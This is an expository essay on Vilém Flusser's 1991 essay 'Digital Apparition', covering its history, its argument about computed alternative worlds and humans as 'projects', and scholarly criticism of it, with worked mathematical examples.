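# Vilém Flusser's "Digital Apparition" and computed alternative worlds

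## The essay and its account of how computers make worlds

"Digital Apparition" (in German "Digitaler Schein") is an essay on computer-generated images by the philosopher Vilém Flusser, published in 1991, the year he died. He argues that computers use algorithms to build alternative worlds of images, sounds and bodies that copy nothing already there, and that these worlds may become as real as the one around us. He concludes that people are ceasing to be subjects facing an objective world and are becoming "projects", beings who design worlds and in doing so design themselves.

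Flusser was born into a Jewish family in Prague. He fled the German occupation in 1939, aged eighteen, and reached Brazil by way of England the following year. The Nazis murdered his parents, sister and grandparents. In São Paulo he did business by day and philosophy by night, according to a remark of his printed in Sander's annotated bibliography, *Flusser-Quellen* (2002). He later taught communication theory there, then returned to Europe in 1972 and settled in the south of France. He gained a wide readership late. Flusser Club's short biography, *Vilém Flusser*, dates his breakthrough to a 1983 book on the philosophy of photography, which he followed in 1985 with a sequel on technical images in general. His publisher Müller-Pohle writes in *Flusser in Europa* that the sequel made it clear that photography had been a pretext for something larger. Flusser died in a car accident in November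 1991, on the way home from a lecture in Prague that covered much of the same ground as the essay.

The essay first appeared on pages 147 to 159 of an anthology, also called *Digitaler Schein*, that the journalist Florian Rötzer edited for the German publisher Suhrkamp. Schweitzer Online's entry for the anthology lists Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio among the other contributors. In *Rötzer*, a review for the magazine *Mediamatic*, Lovink (1992) counted Flusser among the prominent authors who "embroider on their own stories" and discussed his essay in one sentence. Andreas Broeckmann's English translation came out in 1996 in Timothy Druckrey's anthology *Electronic Culture*, and the German text was reprinted in 1997 in *Medienkultur*, a collection of Flusser's writings. Gregor Adlešič's Slovene translation, *Digitalni videz*, contains some slips.

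### Schein and the opening question

German *Schein* has no single English equivalent. It means the way a thing appears, with a hint that the appearance may be false, and it also means shine or glow. Broeckmann translated it as "apparition". Sander records that the architecture magazine *Arch+* printed an English summary in 1992 under the title "Digital Appearance". Flusser adds another sense by claiming that the word shares a root with *schön*, "beautiful". Etymological dictionaries don't support this, since they trace *schön* to the verb for looking and *Schein* to the verb for shining. The link still matters to him because it lets one word cover both the beauty of art and its falseness.

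Flusser begins with what was then starting to appear on computer screens: lines assembled from point elements (the smallest units, such as pixels), then surfaces, and soon moving bodies. These bodies have colour and can make sounds, and he expects that people will soon touch, smell and taste them. With artificial intelligence built in, they could even converse. He asks why people distrust these synthetic images, sounds and holograms, and insult them with the word *Schein*.

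Flusser considers two answers to why people distrust alternative worlds. The first is that these worlds are only swarms of simulated points, foggy pictures that vanish into nothing. He calls this hasty, because the table he is writing on is also a swarm of points, though a denser one. The second is that people made these worlds themselves, whereas the surrounding world is given. He draws on the Latin, in which *data* are things given and *facts* are things made, so an alternative world consists of facts in the original sense. People distrust artificial things, especially art, which they consider beautiful but a lie. This raises a further question, which in the English text in Druckrey's *Electronic Culture* (1996) reads: "why does the apparition deceive? Is there anything that does not deceive?"

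Flusser insists that this is the decisive question and that anyone who discusses digital apparition must face it. A complaint about computer graphics has become a very old problem in the theory of knowledge. (The Slovene text reads, in our translation, that it is "not a serious question", but he presumably wrote that it is not a new one, since the reason he gives is that it has troubled people since the pre-Socratics.) He thinks the problem became acute at the start of the modern age, when people discovered that they had to calculate the world, not just observe and describe it, if they wanted to understand and control it. This is why he spends more than half of an essay about screens on history.

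### From the bishop's shoe to the algorithm

Flusser tells this history to make a point, and it should not be read as scholarship. He opens it with "roughly like this", names no craftsman, town or date, and afterwards calls it a much shortened account. Sander notes that the typescript carried a remark calling it a starting point for a conversation with Rötzer. The introduction to *Flusseriana* (2015), a glossary of Flusser's thought from ZKM, the media art centre in Karlsruhe, describes this approach as his general habit, saying he wanted people to think fast, unconventionally and without needless academic ballast.

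In Flusser's account, theory in the Middle Ages meant looking at unchanging forms. The bishop could see these forms, including an ideal shoe, and he set the "just price" of a cobbler's shoe by judging how close it came to the ideal. Early in the Renaissance the craftsmen rebelled. They wanted a market where supply and demand would settle what a shoe was worth, and they denied that there was any ideal shoe to look at, since cobblers had invented the form of the shoe and could go on improving it. *Change of Paradigms* (Flusser, 2002), the English version of the Prague lecture, tells the same story about a table and describes craft as stuffing material into a form while the material defends itself.

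Once there is no ideal shoe, forms are models that people make, try out and alter. Flusser connects the word "modern" with this idea. The meaning of theory also changes. A theorist now builds a model from observations and tests it by experiment.

The story is thin as economic history. Medieval theologians mostly identified the just price with what a thing commonly fetched on the market, and when anyone did fix prices, it was more often a town council or a guild than a bishop. Flusser attributes a Platonic theory of forms to the bishop and a modern idea of the free market to the cobbler. But he uses the story to contrast two attitudes to form, as something one finds and as something one makes, and that contrast does not depend on who set the price of shoes.

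The theorists then moved out of the cathedral and the monastery into the workshop, which for Flusser includes the university, the technical college and the industrial laboratory. There they were surprised to find that the models that worked were algorithms rather than pictures or texts. Flusser uses "algorithm" loosely for anything formulated in numbers. He alludes to the Renaissance idea of nature as a book, and says that the book turned out to be written in numerical code.

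This mattered because the theorists had always been people of letters. Flusser points out that European writing is an alphanumeric code, which mixes letters and numerals. Letters stand for the sounds of speech and run in a line, and he believes that centuries of reading lines taught people to think in sequences of cause and effect, which he calls historical consciousness. Numerals stand for quantities and do not depend on speech, so a "5" is the same in a German sentence as in a Slovene one (our example). He calls thinking in numbers, structures and models formal consciousness, and he finds it as early as the Bronze Age, on clay tablets with plans for canal works. He regards the people who drew those plans as ancestors of today's computer artists, since they too drew things that did not exist yet. Flusser's 1988 essay *Crisis of Linearity* describes the difference in spatial terms, with letters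 turning the surface of a picture into lines and numbers breaking it into points and intervals. He believes that most people still think in lines, and that this divides society into a few programmers and the many whom they program.

### The gaps between the numbers

Descartes, in the seventeenth century, was looking for something that does not deceive. In Flusser's paraphrase, he found it in clear, distinct and disciplined thinking, which has to be numerical. Numerical thinking is clear and distinct because an interval separates each number from every other, and disciplined because whoever uses numbers must obey the rules of adding and subtracting. This is a free reading of Descartes, who did admire mathematics for its certainty, but whose first certainty was that he was thinking, which does not involve arithmetic.

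If the mind (Descartes's "thinking thing") works in numbers, it is full of holes, while the physical world (his "extended thing") has none. Flusser says the world therefore slips through the gaps when the mind is laid over it. Descartes tried to prevent this with analytic geometry, which assigns a set of numbers to each point in space. On Flusser's account, Newton and Leibniz went further with calculus, introducing new numbers to fill the intervals. From then on, one could write a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change, for anything in the world. People seemed to have become omniscient, and also omnipotent, because a model of a thing is also a recipe for making it. Flusser finds this mood as early as the fifteenth century, when Cardinal Nicholas of Cusa remarked that God cannot know better than we do that one and one are two.

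A mathematician would object to some of this, because whole numbers have gaps between them but the real numbers, which include every fraction and every endless decimal, have none. Mathematicians worked this out rigorously only in the nineteenth century, whereas Newton and Leibniz supplied rules for handling rates of change. In *Crisis of Linearity* Flusser mentions 1.1 as a number between 1 and 2, but still maintains that the interval can never be full. He is wrong about the number line, but right about numbers that somebody has actually written down, because any list of decimals has spaces between its entries. A digital computer can store only finitely many numbers, so Flusser's gap describes the computers he goes on to discuss rather well, even though it is a poor account of Descartes.

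The trouble began when engineers wanted to use the equations. To build a bridge, an engineer first has to turn them back into ordinary numbers. Flusser claims that for complex equations this could take longer than the universe is expected to last, and that all interesting problems are complex. He writes, "We are not omnipotent, although we are omniscient" (our translation).

A small example, ours and not his, shows what turning an equation back into numbers involves. Take

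dy/dt = y, with y(0) = 1.

This equation describes a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size. The simplest way to estimate its size at t = 1 is to hold the rate fixed for a short step, move forward, and then correct the rate. With two steps of length 0.5, each step multiplies the quantity by 1.5, giving 1, 1.5, 2.25. With ten steps of length 0.1, each step multiplies it by 1.1, and the result is about 2.59. A thousand steps give 2.717, and the exact value is the number e, about 2.718. The equation determines the answer, but the digits come only by repetition, and with this method each further correct digit takes roughly ten times as many steps. The steps are also another instance of Flusser's intervals, since the true curve is continuous and the calculation jumps across it, however small the steps are.

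That equation has a known exact solution, but the equations for air flowing over a wing in general do not, and approximating a solution takes many calculations. Suppose an engineer divides the air into a million points and follows them through a million moments, which makes a trillion updates. A person who did one update every ten seconds would need more than 300,000 years, while a machine that did a billion a second would need about seventeen minutes.

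Flusser describes hundreds of people sitting in engineers' offices at the start of the twentieth century, filling sheets with figures and failing to solve problems that were already solved in theory. He goes too far when he says that differential equations were useless in practice in almost every case. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two helpers calculated the return of Halley's comet by hand and were off by only about a month. Flusser is closer to the record on why people built fast calculating machines. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to produce artillery firing tables, which meant using differential equations to calculate a shell's path step by step, much as above.

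### Calculation and computation

Flusser picks out two properties of these machines that nobody had foreseen. One concerns calculation, by which he means breaking a thing down into separate, countable elements. Mathematicians had spent centuries devising ever more elegant methods for it. Flusser says the machines don't need elegant methods, because they count using only 1 and 0, so fast that they outdo the greatest mathematicians. He concludes that calculation, once ranked among the highest human abilities, is mechanical and therefore beneath human dignity. People are left to program the machines, which requires studying the structures of the number world instead of doing sums in it. He thinks the same will hold for other kinds of thinking, including decision-making.

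The claim about elegance does not hold up. The method used earlier for the growth equation can be improved a little by having each step also allow for the change in the rate during that step. The multiplier for a step of 0.5 is then 1.625 instead of 1.5, and two steps give 2.64, which is closer to the true value than ten steps of the crude method. On large problems such refinements decide whether a calculation finishes at all, so fast machines made good methods more valuable. Flusser also moves from arithmetic to mathematical thinking as a whole without explaining why what is true of the first should be true of the second.

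The machines' other property, which matters more to his argument, is that they can also put the numbers back together into structures. Flusser reserves the word "computation" for assembling point elements into lines, surfaces, bodies or worlds. He uses "calculation" for taking things apart, though the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary English. He compares this to genetics, where biologists break life down into genes and genetic engineers can then recombine the genes into an artificial living thing. In the same way, he writes, computers can project alternative worlds out of algorithms, and these can be as concrete as the world around us.

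This account builds on Flusser's earlier work on photography. He calls an image made by an apparatus a technical image. An apparatus is a device, such as a camera or a computer, that works through a program and draws its users into that program. In *Flusser's Belief*, Levi Strauss quotes the underlying distinction: "traditional images signify phenomena whereas technical images signify concepts." A painter depicts a pony after looking at one, but a camera has optics and chemistry built into it, so for Flusser a photograph of a pony is primarily an image of those concepts, even though it looks like the animal. *Between Benjamin and McLuhan*, an article on his media theory, reads his writing on apparatuses as a warning about a society under their control and compares it with Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, though little of that warning remains in the 1991 essay.

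In *Crisis of Linearity* Flusser calls the camera a primitive computer. It catches light, breaks it into bits, stores them and assembles them into a picture. But the light still comes from real objects, so he counts photographs, films and videos as transitional. A synthetic image of an airplane can be made without a real airplane, since it represents a calculation and models a possible airplane.

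Flusser then goes much further, claiming that in the projected worlds people can realise whatever they can think mathematically, including things that are impossible in their surroundings. He admits that the computers of his day could not do this, but sees no obstacle in principle. His two examples are four-dimensional bodies and, in the Slovene text, "little men of almond bread" (our translation). The translator evidently took a reference to the Mandelbrot set literally. The set is named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, whose surname means "almond bread" in German, and Germans call it the *Apfelmännchen*, or "little apple man".

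Flusser only mentions the Mandelbrot set, so the working here is again ours, but the figure is easy to construct and shows what he means by computation better than anything else in the essay. For a given number c, one starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with x² + c. If c = −1, the values alternate between 0 and −1, so they stay bounded. If c = 1, they grow without limit: 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on. The same test works when c is a complex number, which has two parts and can be plotted as a point on a plane. To draw the figure, a computer runs the test at each point of a fine grid, colouring the point black if the values still seem bounded after a few hundred repetitions and white if they escape. A grid of a thousand by a thousand requires a million separate tests, each using only multiplication and addition. The coloured points show a heart-shaped body with round buds on it, smaller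 buds on those, and tiny copies of the whole scattered around the edge, all produced by calculation rather than recorded by a camera or copied by a draughtsman.

The Mandelbrot set fits less neatly with Flusser's other claim, that people distrust alternative worlds because they designed them. Someone chose the rule x² + c, but nobody designed the heart and buds it produces, and anyone who runs the same rule gets the same shape. Mandelbrot himself mistook the specks around the main body in his early printouts for separate islands. In 1982, Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that they are all connected by filaments too fine to appear in those pictures.

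## Why Flusser says given and computed worlds differ only in degree

Flusser claims that a computed object could become as real as a piece of furniture because the two differ only in degree, although nobody mistakes a picture of the Mandelbrot set for an object in the room. His argument has four steps. He starts it on the essay's first page, breaks off for the history of numbers, and finishes it in the last third.

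1. The table he writes on is a swarm of points. Once a hologram can show that table just as densely, our senses won't be able to tell the two apart. So either both are real or both are ghostly.
2. One difference seems to remain, which is that people made the computed table's world and found the other one. But science may find in nature only the number code that it projected there, and then the given world is something made as well.
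3. If everything deceives, the word "apparition" no longer marks anything off, and only "digital" is left of the essay's title. Everything consists of point elements, and a thing is more real the more densely they lie.
4. Nobody can then claim objective knowledge, so beauty becomes the criterion of truth. Science turns out to be a kind of art, and the real is what people concretely experience.

### Two tables

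Flusser had used a table in this way before. Schwendener's *Vilém Flusser: On Fiction, Truth, and Envisioning* describes a 1966 newspaper essay in which Flusser looked at a table as an industrial product, a work of art and a field of forces, solid and hollow at once. He asked which view was true, and suggested that the table might be the sum of all these fictions. By 1991 he could imagine a machine that would build a second table out of light.

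The hollow table appears earlier, in a 1928 book by the astronomer Arthur Eddington. He opened it by describing two tables, the familiar solid one and the scientific one, which is mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied in 1937 that people learn what "solid" means from things like planks. Physics can therefore explain what makes a plank solid, but it can't show that the plank isn't solid. Her reply also works against Flusser's word "ghostly", because a table stops a hand, as a ghost would not, however much empty space a physicist finds in it.

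Flusser's table also holds up his typewriter, which a hologram cannot do because it is only a pattern of light. If engineers gave the hologram's user gloves that pressed on the fingers wherever the edge of the table seemed to be (our example), the user would both see and feel a table, but the typewriter would still fall on the floor. If the engineers somehow made the hologram bear weight, they would have built a table out of an unusual material. It would be a table because it carried the typewriter, whether or not anyone could see or feel a difference from the old one.

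Step 1 therefore fails as stated. *Das Ding namens Computer* (Alpsancar, 2012), a critical study of Flusser's idea of the computer, traces the error to his failure to separate claims about what exists from claims about what people can know. Our inability to tell two tables apart with our senses doesn't settle whether the tables themselves differ.

Flusser could answer that he is talking about whole worlds, and that in a computed world a computed table would hold up a computed typewriter. This is a better argument than the one in the essay, but the two worlds would still differ because the computed one depends on the given one. Switching off the computer would remove the computed table and typewriter, while burning the computed table would not harm the desk under the computer. The essay gives no reason to think that the given world depends on a machine in the same way.

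### What science finds in nature

Step 2 rests on a survey of the sciences. Flusser says that calculating thought has penetrated everything we study with it, until the phenomena took on the grainy structure of that thought. Physics now has particles, biology has genes, neurophysiology has point-like stimuli, linguistics has phonemes and psychology has "actomes", or units of action. He asks whether quarks are still parts of the world or just signs used in calculating thought. When we think numerically, we might be projecting our own code onto the world and then retrieving it, rather than gaining any knowledge of the world.

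From this Flusser derives a growing suspicion. At first people suspected that the equations called laws of nature had merely taken nature's place. Later they suspected that the entire universe, from the Big Bang to its end, was a project of calculating thought, and that experiments recover this project. (The Slovene translation has "hatred" for what must be "suspicion", and its universe ends in "commodity methods", presumably a misreading of *Wärmetod*, "heat death".) In his Prague lecture Flusser asked, "Is it not as if we only discover what we ourselves have invented?" He denied that this was solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If the world is our projection, he said, we too are nothing but this projection, and there is no subject without an object.

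Carrillo Canán, in *Deception and the "Magic" of "Technical Images" According to Flusser*, traces this way of thinking to Kant, who held that the mind gives experience its form. Flusser replaces Kant's fixed forms with codes such as images and writing, which change over history. But Carrillo Canán also finds that Flusser elsewhere doesn't question the truth of scientific texts. There he complains that they describe a universe nobody can experience, so the knowledge is correct but has no bearing on life. Flusser goes further in the 1991 essay, though he qualifies the claim with "perhaps".

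Going further creates a conflict between two steps of the argument. Step 1 relies on physics to describe the table as a swarm of points. Step 2 suggests that these points may be numbers we projected onto the world ourselves, in which case they give us no reason to consider the table less real. Alpsancar makes the related objection that Flusser treats a model of matter as if it were matter. Descartes recommended dividing a problem into parts as one of several rules for reasoning well, and Flusser turns this method into a picture of what the world consists of.

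Measurements can also contradict predictions. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's equations predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. People had chosen the equations and the unit, but not the size of the discrepancy, which went unexplained for decades. The discrepancy is a *datum* in Flusser's sense, a thing given. Scientists would not get such unwanted results if they only ever recovered what they had projected.

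Part of step 2 survives if, as Alpsancar proposes, we read Flusser's talk of dissolving matter as a claim about how deeply technology can now change things. Chemists produce materials that did not exist before, whereas a joiner only reshapes wood. An organism with recombined genes, one of Flusser's own examples, is partly found and partly made. The line between data and facts is harder to draw in such cases, but accepting this doesn't require doubting that there are data.

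### Density and what the eye can see

In step 3 Flusser takes the word "apparition" to its limit. If everything deceives, then everything is digital apparition, including the typewriter, the fingers on its keys and the thoughts they are typing. A word that applies to everything distinguishes nothing, so he drops it. The same reasoning would get rid of "digital", which also applies to everything, but he saves that word by giving it degrees. The German phrase, which Alpsancar quotes, is *Dichte der Streuung*, the density with which the points are scattered. What we call real, on this view, are the places where point elements crowd together and realise their possibilities. Where they are sparse, a thing is merely potential. (He describes the self in the same terms.)

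Taken literally, the measure implies that a lead table is about sixteen times as real as an oak one, which nobody thinks. Protons and neutrons make up almost all the mass of ordinary matter, and lead has about sixteen times as many of them per cubic centimetre as oak.

Perhaps Flusser means only that a denser image is more convincing. That is true up to a point, and one can calculate the point. The example is ours. A person with normal sight can separate two dots if they are about one arcminute apart, which is a sixtieth of a degree. At a reading distance of 30 cm, this angle corresponds to a gap of

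300 mm × tan(1/60°) ≈ 0.087 mm.

An inch is 25.4 mm, so about 290 such gaps fit into it. On a screen with 100 points per inch, the viewer can still pick out the points, but at about 290 they merge. A screen with 600 points per inch has more than four times as many points in the same area, so its picture is far more real if measured by density, yet from 30 cm it looks no different. The threshold also changes with the viewer's distance, even though the screen stays the same. It is about 580 points per inch at 15 cm and about 145 at 60 cm.

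This matters because Flusser uses both measures. In step 3 he treats the real as a question of density, and in step 4 as a question of what people concretely experience, as if the two went together. They also diverge when density is low, since a friend's voice on a bad telephone line is a thin signal but can be the most real thing someone experiences that day.

Flusser had doubts about whether density separates material objects from holograms. In another essay, *Hintergründe* ("Backgrounds"), which Alpsancar quotes, he considers saying that material objects are bundles of rays packed more tightly than a hologram, so that they fool our fingers as well as our eyes. He then rejects the idea, because material objects are also a nothing with point-like particles whirling in it. "Digital Apparition" gives a different answer, and he seems never to have chosen between the two.

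### Beauty and evidence

Once the "childish" wish for objective knowledge is gone, Flusser writes, people will judge knowledge by aesthetic standards. He says they already do, considering Copernicus better than Ptolemy and Einstein better than Newton because their models are more elegant. What is new, in his view, is that beauty must now serve as "the only acceptable criterion of truth" (our translation). He praises scientists for being computer artists before there were computers, and he expects the other arts to follow science by giving up rules of thumb and becoming exact.

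Copernicus is the better of Flusser's two examples. When his system appeared in 1543, it predicted the positions of the planets little better than Ptolemy's and also needed small extra circles. It appealed mainly because it explained several puzzling facts at once, such as why planets sometimes seem to run backwards. Observation, rather than elegance, ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon, which that arrangement does not allow.

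Einstein's theory of gravity is elegant in its principles but much harder to calculate with than Newton's. Physicists had firmer reasons than elegance for preferring it. It accounted for the 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained, and it predicted that the sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory implies. Eddington helped measure the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

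A beautiful model can also be false. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed an elegant but wrong explanation for the distances of the six known planets, fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. He remained fond of the idea all his life, but he later rejected a carefully built model of the orbit of Mars because it missed the observations by eight arcminutes.

Flusser's Prague lecture is hard to reconcile with the essay on this point. In the lecture, he says that Newton still holds for things we measure in centimetres and seconds, Einstein for those we measure in light-years, and quantum mechanics for the very small. "Holds" can't mean "is beautiful", since Newton's mechanics doesn't get uglier as distances grow. A weaker version of step 4 would be reasonable, namely that when two models fit the evidence equally well, scientists may prefer the more elegant one. Flusser himself says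 this is nothing new, and his addition is the word "only".

Flusser's idea of beauty is also broader than taste. He connects it with the Greek verb for perceiving, which gave us "aesthetic" and which he translates as "to experience". He says alternative worlds will be realities in which we live to the extent that we find them beautiful. But people experience a toothache very concretely without finding it beautiful. In *Vilém Flusser, Fabulist of Worlds*, Felinto quotes another passage, where Flusser defines the real as what is "efficiently and conscientiously computed in forms" and the unreal, dreams included, as what is clumsily computed. This adds workmanship to density and experience as a third measure of reality. It suits a designer, who can tell good work from bad, but it would also count a well-made forgery as real.

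### A world with nothing outside it

Flusser's account of science can't explain Mercury, but it describes a computed world rather well, and the most thorough criticism starts there. In *Can We Think Computation in Images or Numbers?*, Krtilova points out that, in his own account, the given world slips through the intervals between the numbers. This stops only when calculating machines produce the world themselves. Reality then proves calculable because only calculable things were included in it, which she calls "a closed circuit". To give our own example, the weather forecast in a computer game can be right every day because the same program produces both the forecast and the rain.

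Krtilova draws here on Heidegger, who held that modern science determines in advance what anyone can find out. She says there may be many alternative worlds, but they are all computed, and people who live among them would have no way of noticing what calculation leaves out. Flusser saw the danger, and she quotes another essay of his from 1991, in which he speaks of "a totalitarian tendency to the quantification of all qualities". The charge is too strong as a description of all science, since astronomers do get numbers that their theories exclude, but it is a fair criticism of "Digital Apparition", because Flusser wants people to move into worlds where such results could no longer occur.

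Her second objection concerns images. Flusser told Florian Rötzer in an interview that pictures generated from numbers make forms of thinking visible, and he hoped for a new philosophy that would work with images instead of arguments. Krtilova answers that images don't show what computers do. A screen gives its user access to the machine's functions. Anyone can open a website's source code, but nobody can watch the code being executed. When the hero of *The Matrix* sees the program behind his world as green signs running down like rain, he is still seeing a picture. Many computations also involve no picture that anybody looks at. In surgery and warfare, computers analyse images as sets of data, and sensors measure temperature without showing it to anyone.

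She is right about the machine, though a picture can still teach something about a rule, as the plots of the Mandelbrot set did.

The third objection is the most serious for Flusser as a critic. In his early book on photography, he wanted people to outwit the camera's program. Later, in *Vom Subjekt zum Projekt*, he describes thinking as a knot in a calculated network. Krtilova asks from what position anyone could then criticise the program, since a critical thought would be one more result of the calculation. The hero of *The Matrix*, for example, could not understand the Matrix as a Matrix if he were only a knot in its network.

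Krtilova finds a reply in *Into the Universe of Technical Images*, Flusser's 1985 sequel to the photography book. He says there that the rules of logic and mathematics come from our own scientific texts rather than being discovered in our surroundings, and that we have begun to recognise them as "rules of play that could also be other than they are". For Krtilova, this means treating computation as one way of dealing with the world, alongside writing and images. She adds that Flusser does this himself, in writing.

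The reply is a good one because it doesn't require a standpoint outside all rules. Someone who plays both chess and draughts, for example, can see that a bishop's diagonal move is a convention. A thought might even be a computation and still compare one program with another. But if the rules could be different, so could the rule that everything counts as a swarm of point elements. Step 3 then becomes one possible description of the table, and Flusser can no longer use it to overrule the others.

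### Knowing and unknowing illusion

A more favourable reading begins with what Flusser means by deception. Restuccia (2022), in *The polysemy of Vilém Flusser's concept of illusion*, distinguishes several things that Flusser calls illusion. One is unknowing illusion, as when people take a photograph for a window on the world and forget that someone built and programmed the camera. Another is belief in bad faith, as when cinemagoers, Flusser says, know how a film is made but would prefer not to. A third is knowing illusion, or fiction, which includes scientific models. In German, the first and third have closely related verbs, *täuschen* (to deceive) and *vortäuschen* (to feign or simulate).

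On this reading Flusser doesn't contrast illusion with a true world behind it. He disliked the word "simulation" because it implies an original that the simulation imitates, and he thought it kept a leftover belief in the absolute. Our nervous system also constructs the world we perceive. We are deceived when we forget that something is a construction, whether it is a hologram or a table. This position is more sensible than the one in step 1. If we accept it, we should ask how a thing came to look as it does, and we can do that without deciding that all things are equally real.

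It also changes the question that Flusser calls decisive, whether there is anything that does not deceive. Alpsancar points out that things don't deceive in the way that people do. A person is mistaken about something in a particular situation, and a comparison can correct the mistake. Restuccia's opening example, Joan Fontcuberta's 1980s photographic series *Herbarium*, illustrates this. Fontcuberta assembled exotic plants from bits of plastic and parts of animals, then presented them in the style of a botanical record, with Latin-sounding names. He left clues in the pictures so that viewers who were fooled could discover that no such plants exist. That discovery requires the difference between true and false, which Flusser proposed in Prague to replace with "probable and improbable".

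Felinto goes further in Flusser's favour and reads him as a philosopher who thought by means of fiction. He suspects the influence of Hans Vaihinger, whose *Philosophy of "As If"* (1911) argued that people get a long way with ideas they know to be false, such as treating a curve as a row of tiny straight lines. Flusser wrote a whole treatise on a vampire squid whose culture is built on deceit, as a distorting mirror for human beings. He liked to repeat that art is better than truth and credited the phrase to Nietzsche, who, according to Felinto, seems never to have written it. (Nietzsche did write that we have art "so as not to perish from the truth".)

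On this reading, alternative worlds are tools for thinking. Restuccia gives one of Flusser's examples, a world whose living things are based on sulphur instead of carbon. A chemist can work out parts of it on paper, and a simulation might let people see and feel what the chemist calculated. Such a world would be worth building even if it never became as real as a table. Vaihinger's fictions are also useful to people who know they are fictions, so this reading keeps Flusser's enthusiasm for models but gives up the levelling of step 3.

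Felinto is uneasy that the fictions that help people imagine other futures can also serve "shady political purposes", and he mentions conspiracy theories and fake news. Schwendener asks whether the relativism of Flusser's generation contributed to this, and answers "Sure", in the way that the internet did. Felinto's remedy is to produce other fictions that value difference and otherness. These may well change what people hope for, but they won't give the correct closing time to a voter who has read a false report that the polling station closes at noon.

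## What it means to be a project instead of a subject

Flusser's essay about computer images ends with a claim about human beings because he reasons about people as he does about tables. The self, he writes, is also a cluster of point elements, and people who understand this can start rearranging the points.

### Thrown under and thrown forward

"Subject" comes from the Latin for "thrown under", "object" from "thrown in the way", and "project" from "thrown forward". German has similar words based on its own verb for throwing, such as *unterwerfen* (to subjugate) and *entwerfen* (to design). Stabrey, in *Prognostik über Generalismus*, counts these among the many words of movement that shape Flusser's thinking. The political sense of "subject", someone who lives under a ruler, also matters to Flusser. In a 1991 lecture quoted in Bröckling's *Das handlungsfähige Projekt?*, he said people were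 beginning to feel that they were projects and no longer underlings: "only now are we free" (our translation).

The history of the word "subject" gives Flusser little support. Medieval philosophers called anything with properties a subject, so a stone was the subject of its hardness. The word only later came to mean a person who knows things, and the Latin doesn't show that knowing something is a kind of servitude.

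Flusser also draws on Heidegger, who said that people find themselves thrown into circumstances they did not choose and design their lives from there. Heidegger thought both were true of everyone at all times, but Flusser treats them as two periods of history, one in which people submit to the world they find and another in which they design alternative worlds.

Flusser's argument starts from the claim that the self has no solid core. He describes the "I" as a knot where possibilities cross, and above all as a knot of relations between people. He mentions the ideas that the conscious self is an iceberg floating in the unconscious and that the nervous system computes the self. He also finds a forerunner in the Jewish and Christian teaching that people are dust. He says that a subject needs an object to face. If things have dissolved into swarms of points, no solid objects remain, so nobody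 can be a subject.

The terms "subject" and "object" depend on each other, as "buyer" and "seller" do. But Stebbing's reply about solid planks applies here too, because a thing made of particles can still stand in someone's way.

Flusser says that when people at computers press keys and produce lines, surfaces and bodies, they realise alternative worlds and thereby themselves. He explained this better in a 1989 manuscript, quoted by Campanelli in *Da soggetti a progetti*, in which he is sitting at his table, writing a contribution. The concrete fact is the intention to write it. Within that intention, he becomes a writer, and the table and typewriter become concrete too. Outside it, all three are only possibilities for writing. He could also become concrete in other relations, for instance as a father or as the wearer of his shirt.

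This is a good account of roles, since nobody is a writer without writing something. It works less well for the whole person, because the same man is the writer, the father and the wearer of the shirt, and if he has a headache, he has it in all three roles. The example also shows that people could realise themselves this way with a typewriter, though Flusser thinks their awareness of doing so is new.

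### Forced to grow up

Flusser insists that the change from subject to project is not a free decision. He says our ancestors had to stand on two legs because an ecological catastrophe left few trees and they had to cross the gaps between them. In the same way, he says, science now forces us to regard things and ourselves as computations. Yet he also makes the change sound like an achievement when he says that we have risen from a slavish position and writes, "We have grown up. We know that we are dreaming" (our translation).

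Becoming a project can be both something that happens to people and something they choose, as growing up is. Nobody decides to go through puberty, but a man of forty can still refuse adult responsibility by leaving his parents to pay his debts. In *Ins Werden geworfen*, Mauer (2023) finds a similar pattern in Flusser's history of media, which moves in stages from handling things through sculpture, pictures and writing to technical images. Humanity had to go through each stage in its time, and every child has to go through them again.

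The comparison with upright posture is weaker. Fossils suggest that early human ancestors already walked on two legs while they lived in woodland, so the shrinking of the forest may not have started them walking upright. More importantly, the two kinds of force differ, because an animal that could not cross open ground might starve, whereas someone who still thinks of a table as a solid object comes to no harm. By Flusser's own account, most people still think in the old way. Joisten complains in *Vilém Flusser's Trans-Anthropocentrism and the Turn "from Subject to Project"* that Flusser habitually turns what is possible or probable into inevitable fact, and "forced" looks like an example.

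Flusser also reconciles compulsion with freedom by denying that freedom consists in choosing. Koppl, in *Die Frage nach der Freiheit*, quotes him saying that decisions can be mechanised and are therefore unworthy of human beings. On this view, machines calculate alternatives and consequences faster and further than we do, so we should leave choosing to them. Freedom would then lie in projecting, or bringing about possibilities that were not among the alternatives. But a machine can rank options only by some standard. A route planner can find the fastest road or the most scenic one, but somebody still has to choose whether speed or scenery matters more today, and that choice is not mechanical.

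### The unfinished book

The essay's closing pages condense an earlier book that Flusser never finished, *Von Subjekt zu Projekt* ("From Subject to Project"). According to Sander, he worked on it in 1988 and 1989, and on a second unfinished book, *Menschwerdung* ("Becoming Human"), in 1990 and 1991. Bollmann published the fragments of both together in 1994 as *Vom Subjekt zum Projekt. Menschwerdung*.

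It is also by far the longest, at about 150 pages. After an introduction, Flusser considers how people might design cities, houses, families, bodies, sex and technology. *Menschwerdung* takes up only 34 pages. It starts from the odd fact that the genus *Homo* now has a single species, and Flusser asks why there should not be a range of ways to become human. He compares a fertilised egg with an amoeba, a baby with an early human, and a teenager in love with the eighteenth century. The volume ends with a text of about 80 pages called *Vorderhand*, a word that means "for the time being" and contains the German word for "hand".

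In Campanelli's summary of the introduction, Flusser describes modern science as a long bending over things, in which scientists hoped to get to the bottom of them but dissolved them into banks of fog. This is why he cares so much about posture. When our ancestors stood up, they freed their hands and faced a world of objects, which made them subjects. They later bent down over those objects, and becoming a project means straightening up again.

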